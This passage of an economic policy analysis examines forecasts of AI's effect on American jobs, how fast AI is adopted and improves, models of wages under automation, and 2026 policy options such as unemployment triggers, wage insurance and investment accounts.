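Capability forecasts estimate which tasks AI could do, and adoption forecasts estimate which of those tasks employers will give it. Employment forecasts also have to estimate how much new work people will find. Someone can therefore expect AI to advance very quickly and still expect few job losses, as the economists in that survey did.

Acemoglu's figures show how much adoption matters. He puts the share of tasks exposed to AI at 20% but assumes that using AI would be profitable for only 23% of those, so 4.6% of all tasks are affected. If employers used AI for every exposed task, the share affected would be more than four times as large without any improvement in the technology. If AI became able to do 60% of tasks and adoption stayed at 23%, the share would be about 14%.

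Forecasts of AI capability vary widely. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) said 2047. In November the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario "AI 2027", gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its members thought that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

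Part of this gap arises because the panel answered in April and May, and AI improved a good deal over the following six months. The milestones are also worded differently, but the AI Futures Project's is at least as demanding in most respects, so the wording does not explain a gap of about 20 years.

Neither group's record settles the matter. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, which is weak evidence of skill at predicting the 2040s. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved quickly. In its previous update, even the member who expected AI to replace the best researchers soonest gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The project built its reputation on warnings of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute gets much of its money from a foundation that also funds work on AI risks.

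### Which predictions can already be scored?

Only a few predictions about AI and jobs have reached their target dates. Fairlie and Wu report that Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face the highest unemployment in years. Their figures show that this did not happen, since the rate was higher in the summer of 2024.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's policies, has concluded that the warnings of mass unemployment were wrong. That conclusion is premature for Amodei's warning, which covers the period to May 2030. The earliest date in his range has passed without a surge in unemployment, and reaching even a 10% rate would take about ten million more unemployed people. Young people's employment in exposed jobs has moved in the direction he predicted, but the decline is 11%, far less than half.

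Acemoglu's estimate is difficult to test because it implies only 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and revisions to productivity figures are often larger than that. A sustained productivity boom that economists could trace to AI would be evidence against it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are the next important ones that can be checked, but they concern AI capability, not job losses.

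| Forecast | What it predicts | Method | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone and 10% to 20% unemployment, in one to five years | Personal judgment | Open until May 2030; unemployment is 4.0% |
| Fink, 2026 | Possibly the highest graduate unemployment in years | Personal judgment | Did not happen in summer 2026 |
| Senate staff, October 2025 | Nearly 100 million US jobs replaced in ten years | ChatGPT's estimates for each occupation | Open until 2035 |
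| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.66% more productivity over ten years | Tasks affected × cost saving | Open until 2034; hard to detect |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2025 | 6% to 7% of US workers displaced | Exposure scores and assumed adoption | Open; about ten years |
| International Monetary Fund, January 2024 | 60% of jobs in advanced economies exposed | Exposure scores | Not a forecast of job losses |
| International Labour Organization, 2025 | A quarter of workers exposed, 3.3% highly | Exposure scores | Not a forecast of job losses |
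| World Economic Forum, newest report | 89 million net new jobs by 2032, 400,000 from AI | Survey of employers | Open until 2032 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | 0.7% fewer jobs at existing firms in three years | Survey of executives | Open until 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Labor force participation of about 55% by 2050 if AI advances rapidly | Survey of economists | Conditional; open until 2050 |
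| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations by about 2047 to 2050 | Survey of experts and superforecasters | Open |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | Members' judgment, based mainly on an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research | Due at the end of 2027 |

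## Which of the commission's assumptions still hold with AI?

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress based its 1966 reassurance on four assumptions: technology spreads slowly, progress will not suddenly speed up, displaced people can do the work that remains, and government can create enough demand to employ them. These assumptions still describe the American economy of late 2026 fairly well. But AI is improving very quickly, and if machines could do every kind of work, the third assumption would fail and the fourth probably would too.

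### How quickly does technology spread?

The commission relied on studies by Frank Lynn and Edwin Mansfield. Lynn examined 20 major innovations and divided the time each took to reach the market into two stages. The table shows the average length of each stage in years.

| Period | From discovery to recognizing its commercial potential | From there to the market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
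| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Almost all the time saved came from people seeing a use for discoveries sooner. Consumer innovations took 20 years on average, and industrial ones took 34. Federally funded innovations took 19 years, compared with 31 for privately funded ones.

Mansfield followed 12 innovations in four industries and found a similar lag before first use, then a further 1 to 15 years before half the firms in an industry had adopted them. He saw only a slight and unclear tendency for newer innovations to spread faster. The commission concluded that a major discovery might take around five years after reaching the market to have a large effect.

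AI reached the market much faster than the commission assumed new technologies would. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI was selling access to a large language model based on it by 2020. Counting from the first neural networks in the 1950s gives a lag of more than 60 years, but that makes little difference to a government today. Developers now often sell a new model within months of training it.

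AI has spread through businesses at a more ordinary pace. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and that about 10% did by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any part of the business, which immediately raised the figure. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that, on the new question, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that rate, half of all businesses would use AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT came out, which is near the middle of Mansfield's range.

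Large firms are further ahead in adopting AI. In Willison's (2026) chart of the Census data, from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Gallup (November 2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

AI has changed little at most firms that use it. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers had been much the same two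 years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

These figures are the best evidence that AI will spread slowly, but they describe how firms used past models. Factories had to rearrange their machinery to benefit from electricity, whereas AI runs on computers that office workers already have, and a developer can give every customer a better model on the same day. AI may also help reorganize a firm, for example by rewriting its software. Adoption could therefore be slow until models become reliable enough to work alone, and then speed up suddenly. For now, new technology reaches the market with little delay but still takes a long time to change most businesses.

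### Has there been a sharp break in progress?

The commission looked for a sharp break in output per hour, and there still isn't one. Direct tests of AI show much faster change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people.

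This horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.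 Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early gains were less impressive than they looked.

AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR studied Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

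The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for training. Models do less well when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

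Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than a test, but one this large is a good reason not to treat test results as a description of what AI can do in an office.

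Progress in AI has departed from past trends, at least in coding and mathematics. But the commission's test was growth in output per hour, which remains in line with past trends.

### Why task length is not job loss

A 27-hour horizon does not mean AI can replace anyone whose tasks take less than 27 hours. A language model cannot change a dressing, for example, even though the task may take a nurse only two minutes. The horizon is also weak evidence of how much of a job consists of self-contained tasks with clear instructions.

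A 50% success rate saves less work than it seems to. Suppose a task takes a programmer 10 hours, and she needs 2 hours to check whether the AI's version is correct. If she checks every version and redoes the half that fail, she spends an average of 7 hours per task:

2 + (0.5 × 10) = 7

The AI cuts her time per task by 30%. If checking took 6 hours, she would spend 11 hours per task and would be faster without it. More reliable models and quicker checking would save more time. Even then, the effect on jobs would depend on how much demand for software grew once it became cheaper.

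### Can displaced people do the work that remains?

The commission assumed that plenty of work would remain and that people could do it. This was not always true even in the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, describe how spinning machines made yarn cheap from the 1770s, which created well-paid work for several hundred thousand handweavers. Factories then automated weaving too. Few other good jobs were available until railways expanded in the 1830s, so most weavers stayed in the trade while their pay fell by more than half. The economist David Ricardo, who had been optimistic about machinery, wrote in 1821 that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be "no demand for labour".

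#### How wages could fall before full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) turned Ricardo's remark into a model. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, work consists of many small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit keeps rising. The economy needs some of every task, so automating the simple ones makes people who do the complex ones more valuable, at least at first.

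But as automation continues, more people crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually there are more than those tasks need, and some people have to compete with machines at work the machines can already do. Wages then fall to what a machine earns for the same work. In the model, people stay scarce and well paid only while:

Share of tasks automated < capital ÷ (capital + labor)

Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital (machines) for each unit of labor, where a unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. If the capital stock never grew, a unit of labor would earn no more than a unit of capital once 82% of tasks were automated (4.6 / 5.6), even though the other 18% still needed people. Doubling the capital would raise that threshold to about 90%. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment adds capital relative to the pace of automation.

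| Pace of automation | What happens to wages in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A rapid burst, with hard tasks left over | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

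Korinek and Suh's results depend on their assumptions. Wages eventually fell even with slow automation when they added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, but rose when they let AI speed up scientific progress.

#### What people would earn after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computing power can do every kind of work. In his model, machines eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People might keep other work, such as crafts or hospitality, because automating it would not be the best use of computing power. Either way, pay has a ceiling:

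Long-run wage ≤ value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

If the computing power needed to replace an accountant costs $30,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant more than that, however rich the country becomes. As the stock of computing power grows, the share of income that goes to workers falls toward zero.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they did not, some could set up a zone without AI, work as people used to, and earn their old pay. But the zone would also need land and energy, and the AI economy might bid up their prices. The argument also covers only total pay, so particular workers could still lose a lot. Pay would change gradually if computing power were the scarce resource, but it could drop suddenly if AI developers lacked only good algorithms and then found them.

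In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from full automation. Restrepo starts his comparison from an economy without computer automation, and they think it is unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers. They also warn that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to stop markets from paying workers what they contribute.

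#### What might keep people in work

Computing power is one limit on full automation. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. By these estimates, the world's computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching the roughly 170 million people in the American labor force would take 11 to 17 years even if capacity doubled every year.

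This is weak reassurance, because the estimate of the world's computing power dates from 2023 and a machine may need far less computation than a brain to do the same task. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Cost may protect jobs for longer. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for some of the work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

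Customers may also prefer human workers. Few would pay to watch robots play tennis, because much of the appeal is watching people struggle. Restrepo doubts this preference extends very far, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI were available at any hour and far more skilled.

Laws could reserve other jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give judges as an example, and in their model, wages keep growing if enough such jobs remain. But it would take a great many, and the public would have to accept higher prices or worse service. Licensing rules already protect doctors and lawyers, so the first people to benefit would probably be well paid.

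The commission's assumption holds for now, since AI can do little physical work and most people who lose their jobs find others. But it depends on a limit to what machines can do, and in Korinek and Suh's model, wages could collapse before machines reached that limit if automation outpaced investment.

### Can demand policy still absorb the displaced?

The table repeats the commission's calculation of how fast output must grow to keep unemployment from rising, first with current figures and then with productivity growth of 5%.

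| | 1966 | 2026 | 2026 with faster productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 2.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Labor force growth | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Yearly fall in hours per worker | 0.4% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Output growth needed | 4.3% | 2.4% | 5.3% |

The labor force figure is the yearly job growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects to 2035, assuming full employment. The 2.1% productivity figure covers only nonfarm businesses, so 2.4% is probably a little too high. If the labor force kept shrinking by about 0.6% a year, as it did in the year to November 2026, growth of 1.5% would be enough. The American economy has grown by a little over 2% a year since 2000, so the task of demand policy is much easier today than it was in 1966.

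If productivity grew by 5% a year but output still grew by only 2.4%, unemployment would rise from 4% to nearly 17% in five years, assuming nobody gave up looking for work and hours stayed the same. Shorter hours could prevent this, but the average working week would have to fall from 40 hours to about 30 within ten years.

Demand has kept up with productivity growth this fast before. In Japan in the 1960s, output per worker grew by more than 8% a year, and unemployment stayed below 2%. Rapid productivity growth also makes it easier to raise spending without causing inflation, because firms can produce more with the same staff. But Japan was catching up with richer countries, and its new factories needed the people who left farming. If AI could produce the extra goods by itself, higher spending would raise output without creating many jobs.

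The United States also has different institutions from those of 1966, as these approximate figures show.

| | Mid-1960s | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Federal debt held by the public, as a share of national output | 34% | 100% |
| Corporate taxes as a share of federal revenue | 23% | 10% |
| Employees who belong to a union | 28% | 10% |
| Unemployed people receiving regular state benefits | 40% | A little over 25% |
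| People aged 65 or over | 9% | 18% |
| Workers per Social Security recipient | 4 | 2.7 |

A tax cut as large as the 1964 one, relative to the economy, would now cost about $600 billion a year. High debt does not rule this out, since Congress approved about $5 trillion in pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021. Unemployment fell from 14.8% to 3.9% in 20 months, but many people were returning to work after temporary closures, and inflation later reached 9%.

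Automation could also reduce tax revenue just when the government needed it. Most federal revenue now comes from payroll taxes and taxes on individual incomes, which are mainly wages. If income moved from workers to companies, Congress would have to change what it taxed.

Unemployment insurance supports spending automatically when people lose their jobs, but it now reaches a smaller share of them. Although the law covers more employees than in 1966, when it left out most farm workers and state and local government staff, many unemployed people do not qualify, have used up their benefits or never apply.

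Because unions are weaker now, fewer workers can bargain for a share of the gains from AI, as the West Coast dockworkers did when their work was mechanized. But inflation may also be less of an obstacle to lowering unemployment through demand policy, since strong unions helped push up wages and prices in the late 1960s.

An aging population slows the growth of the labor force, so the economy needs fewer new jobs, and older people need care that machines cannot yet provide. But pensions and health care take up money that could pay for other programs, and older workers who lose their jobs find it harder to get new ones than younger workers do.

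| Assumption | Evidence in 1966 | Evidence in 2026 | What would show that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology spreads slowly | 14 years from discovery to market, then about five more before a large effect | AI reached the market in about three years; a quarter of businesses use it, but few report changes in employment | The share of businesses reporting that AI changed their employment rises from about 4% to a quarter or more within two years |
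| No sharp break in progress | Output per hour grew by 3.2% a year, up from 2% before 1947 | AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, but output per hour grew by only 2.1% | Output per hour grows by more than 4% a year for several years, not just after a recession |
| Displaced people can do the remaining work | Unemployment fell most among the least educated in 1965 | Unemployment is 4%, but employers are hiring fewer young people in exposed jobs | Real wages fall in most occupations while output grows quickly |
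| Demand policy can absorb the displaced | Unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% after the 1964 tax cut | Output needs to grow by only about 2.4% a year, but debt is much higher and fewer unemployed people get benefits | Higher spending raises output for several years, but employment does not grow |

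## How should governments plan when AI job forecasts conflict?

Governments can plan for AI without agreeing on a forecast. They can compare how each policy would perform in several scenarios, make the cheap preparations that would help in most of them, and design larger programs that start automatically if conditions worsen. This approach only works if the programs start quickly, because responding late can cost more than acting too early. The United States has many such proposals, but Congress has passed none of the major ones.

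### Planning with scenarios

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs range from almost nothing to the loss of most American jobs, so a government that chooses policy to suit a single forecast is relying on one forecaster to be right. It can instead describe a few different futures, without deciding which is most likely, and work out what each policy would cost in each of them. The National Academies' *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (2024) describes a report to Congress that set out such scenarios. New York City's comptroller has done the same for the city's finances, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026).

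Suppose a government can wait, prepare a program that starts when a trigger is met, or begin a large program now. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars. Each cost is spending plus harm to workers, minus benefits such as the taxes people pay after they return to work. The large program therefore costs least when displacement is severe and more people need it.

| Policy | Small displacement | Moderate | Severe |
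|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 150 |
| Prepared program with a trigger | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Large program now | 50 | 45 | 40 |

No policy is cheapest in every column. One way to choose is to calculate how much the government would regret each policy once it knew which scenario had come true:

Regret = cost of the policy − lowest cost of any policy in that scenario

If displacement is severe, for example, waiting costs 150 and the large program would have cost 40, so the regret is 110.

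| Policy | Small displacement | Moderate | Severe | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 25 | 110 | 110 |
| Prepared program with a trigger | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Large program now | 50 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the policy whose greatest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Under this rule, governments would choose the prepared program.

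Now suppose the prepared program starts late, which raises its cost under severe displacement from 60 to 95. Its greatest regret rises to 55, so the large program becomes the better choice, with a greatest regret of 50. The two policies tie when the late program costs 90. If each month of delay added $5 billion, the prepared program would reach that cost after six months. With any longer delay, the government would have done better to start the large program at once.

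Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which is useful when forecasters disagree so much but can lead a government to spend heavily to avoid something very unlikely. Suppose the chances of small, moderate and severe displacement are 60%, 30% and 10%. The average cost is then 27 for waiting, 47.5 for the large program and 17 for the prepared program, even if it starts late. The large program costs less on average than the late-starting prepared program only if the chance of severe displacement is above roughly 35% to 45%, depending on how likely moderate displacement is. Waiting costs more on average than a prepared program that starts on time once the chance of severe displacement exceeds about 5%.

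The case for a large program now depends on either severe displacement being quite likely or government responding very slowly. Officials can't do much about how likely displacement is, but they can speed up the government's response.

### Preparations that help in most scenarios

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compared the views of people excited about AI's effect on jobs with the views of people alarmed by it. It recommended collecting better data and running trials of wage insurance and applied training. These steps would be useful whichever group is right.

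Repairing the system that pays unemployment benefits may be the best value of all. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) notes in its economic policy framework that many states still use old computer systems that could not handle the number of pandemic claims. These states took months to deliver emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments. A faster system would help in any recession, whether or not AI caused it.

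Programs can also deliver help faster if people do not have to prove why they lost their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends better support for people who lose a job for any reason. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, some investigators blamed trade for layoffs much more readily than others did. Deciding whether AI caused a layoff would be even harder. An investigator can look up steel imports, but a firm that uses AI while its sales are falling may not know why it needs fewer people.

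### Which indicator should trigger what?

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts or enlarges a policy when an indicator passes a threshold. The best-known American example is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as a way to start automatic payments to households. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months. If the latest average is at least half a percentage point above that low, a recession has probably begun. For example, if the low was 4.0%, an average of 4.5% would meet the rule.

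The rule would have detected every American recession since 1970 within a few months of its start, though it gave a false alarm in mid-2024. It could also detect some displacement, because firms tend to automate when business is bad. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* describes research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession.

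But the Sahm rule would miss a slow rise. If unemployment rose 0.4 points a year, it would double from 4% to 8% in a decade without triggering the rule. The half-point rise that Goldman Sachs expects from AI over about ten years would be far too gradual to trigger it.

Unemployment figures also miss some of the harm. They leave out graduates who go back to college because they cannot find a first job, and accountants who move straight into jobs that pay half as much.

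Benefit claims are an even weaker guide. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, found that claims did not rise in 2026 when unemployment did. New graduates usually haven't worked enough to qualify for benefits.

In the United States, the Extended Benefits program, created in 1970, already triggers extra weeks of unemployment payments in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that it can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions too. The program can also stop too soon. Under one of its rules, a state's unemployment rate must be at least 10% higher than it was in one of the previous two years. If AI pushed unemployment to 9% and it stayed there, the extra weeks would end after about two years because the rate was no longer rising, even though no more jobs would be available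 than before.

Anthropic would rely mainly on the level of unemployment, with one set of policies for a rate of about 5%, another for about 10%, and a third for rates above any in American history. These thresholds are easy to understand, but the national rate has reached 10% in only three periods since World War II, so a program that began only at that level would have missed most recessions. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labor force participation, underemployment and the labor share. At 10% unemployment, it would also pay people who have searched for a first job for some time without finding one.

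Each indicator misses something, so it makes more sense to match each one to a response than to look for a single best indicator. The table shows one way to do this.

| Indicator | What it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast rise in national unemployment | Longer benefits and payments to households | Misses slow rises |
| High unemployment in a state | Longer benefits and public jobs there | Often comes late |
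| Young people's employment falling behind older workers' | Hiring subsidies and paid first jobs | Changes in schooling also affect it |
| Displaced workers taking larger pay cuts | Wage insurance for more age groups | The main survey is held only every two years |
| Labor share falling while productivity grows quickly | Higher taxes on capital and a broader income floor | Has many causes, and statisticians often revise it |

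Governments can set a low threshold for starting a cheap program. For example, a rule that started hiring subsidies once young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 10% would already have taken effect. The subsidies would have gone to a group that was having trouble, however much AI contributed to the fall. An income floor costs far more and is harder to withdraw, so it should require stronger evidence, such as two indicators staying past their thresholds for a year.

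### Better data

Good triggers need better statistics. Access Partnership (2026) found that 71% of the 21 countries it studied publish medium- or long-term job projections, but that none models what would happen if AI took over particular tasks. Only 57% publish labor force data monthly. The report carries the name of Workday, which sells personnel software.

In November 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report each quarter on layoffs and unfilled jobs caused by AI. The reports on unfilled jobs would matter more if AI mostly reduces hiring. But employers would decide for themselves what AI had caused, which is also a weakness of New York's question about automation.

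Facts that need no interpretation would be more reliable. ARI (2025), an advocacy group, wants the government to improve its survey of businesses' use of AI and to follow individual workers for years. States already collect quarterly pay records for nearly every employee to run unemployment insurance, but most states' records omit occupation and hours. If states added both, officials could see within months whether customer service workers at firms that use AI were losing hours, changing occupation or taking pay cuts.

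The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, suggests ways for the hub to collect data often enough to be useful. Anthropic goes further and wants AI developers, including itself, to report how customers use their systems.

### Weighing the 2026 proposals

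Brookings sorts current policy ideas into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" reduce the harm of losing a job, and "shifts" change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth AI creates. The framework is useful because policies from different groups do not compete directly. For example, longer unemployment benefits will not stop a firm from automating, and a tax on AI will not help a laid-off worker cover next month's rent. But the report recommends "all of the above", which gives little guidance to a government that can afford only some of these policies.

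#### Longer benefits and wage insurance

The most detailed buffer proposed in Congress is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026. In *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, Blake (2026) reports that it would pay benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. Gig workers and others outside the regular system would get a "jobseeker's allowance". People displaced by new technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while retraining. Blake thinks the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Senate.

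Benefits average a little under $500 a week, so 26 extra weeks would cost about $12,500 for each person who used them all. If three million people did, the total would be around $37 billion, not counting the bill's other changes. Nearly all of that would be spent when unemployment was high and families' spending was weak. Anthropic cites studies of the 2008 recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. Still, 8.5% is a high threshold. The retraining payments could start at any time, but they would require showing that technology caused the job loss.

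The economist Robert Litan sets out a separate plan for "transition insurance", and its costs, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. In earlier work, from 2005, he and two colleagues estimated that wage insurance covering half of a displaced worker's pay cut for up to two years would cost about $25 a year per American worker. That would be roughly $7 billion a year today, after allowing for inflation and a larger workforce. Wage insurance suits small or moderate displacement, since it pays nothing to people who cannot find any job.

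Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The worked example supports this argument for cheap preparations and programs with triggers, but not for every program, because uncertainty is also a good reason not to spend heavily on one scenario.

#### Taxing AI and sharing its ownership

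Some proposals would tax AI itself. Wyden wants an excise tax on data centers and an end to several of their tax breaks, and other proposals would tax each unit of text that an AI system processes. These taxes would raise money from a growing industry, but they would fall as heavily on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses as on a firm that uses it to replace clerks.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, favor technology that makes people's skills more valuable. According to Brookings, they would encourage it through government purchasing and by taxing labor and capital more equally. In 2020, Acemoglu and two other colleagues estimated that the American tax system took more than 25% of the return to labor but only about 5% of the return to software and equipment. Narrowing that gap would give employers less reason to automate work that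 machines do barely better than people. This would be worth considering even if AI had little effect on jobs, though it would also make useful investment more expensive.

Shared ownership is meant for a future in which much less income comes from work. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts with $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic wants to extend accounts like these to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in exposed occupations, and possibly to fund them with shares in AI companies. Giving $1,000 to each of the roughly 200 million Americans aged 18 to 64 would cost $200 billion. If the money grew by 5% a year after inflation, each account would hold about $1,630 after ten years, less than two weeks' pay for a typical full-time worker. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people displaced soon. Accounts large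 enough to live on would need far more money. If they held AI shares, they would also give voters a reason to oppose rules that reduced AI companies' profits.

#### Slowing adoption

The economic case for slowing automation is that firms consider their own savings but not the losses of the workers they displace, who often cannot borrow enough to support themselves while they retrain. A slower pace would give those workers more time to adjust, and wages did better in Korinek and Suh's simulations when automation was gradual.

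Anthropic, an AI developer, says it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10%. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. But 10% is very late to begin writing such rules, and nobody has tested them on a large scale. Officials would have to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, and the same software often does both. The country would also give up some of the higher output that could pay for other policies.

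| Proposal | Likely cost | Evidence | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Low until unemployment rises | Good for supporting incomes; creates few jobs directly | Moderate displacement |
| Wage insurance | About $7 billion a year, on Litan's older estimate | Good for Americans around 50, mixed abroad | Small or moderate |
| More equal taxes on labor and capital | Some lost investment | Mostly theory | Any |
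| Taxes on AI use or data centers | Raise revenue but discourage useful AI too | Mostly theory | Severe |
| Investment accounts | $200 billion for $1,000 per working-age adult | Little on displaced workers | Severe, if it comes late |
| Slowing adoption | Lost output | Theory and a few narrow laws | Severe and sudden |

### The case against acting early

Solon and Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that earlier efforts to ease workers into new jobs did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. They fear that new benefits could leave millions of people idle.

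The argument for waiting has some historical support. In 1962, for example, Congress created a training program for a wave of automation job losses that did not arrive. Planners of training programs also need to know which occupations will be hiring, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has often predicted this incorrectly. A government that waits a year or two will know more about which jobs AI affects, and it can borrow later if it has not already spent the money.

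But Solon and Gramm go too far in dismissing past programs, since personal help with job searches and wage insurance for older workers both had good results. The concern that benefits encourage idleness also applies less to benefits that become more generous only when jobs are scarce. Their argument is strongest against a large permanent program begun now, which would be expensive if displacement turned out to be small, and much weaker against a program that costs little until a trigger is met.

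Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* takes a middle position. It predicts that AI's effects will be uneven and recommends targeted, adaptable policies rather than sweeping ones.

### What governments have enacted

Members of Congress have introduced a series of bills on AI and jobs, many of which would create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Apart from the children's accounts, the most relevant federal law is a 2025 change that lets low-income students use Pell grants for job training courses as short as eight weeks. It took effect in July 2026 and was not written with AI in mind.

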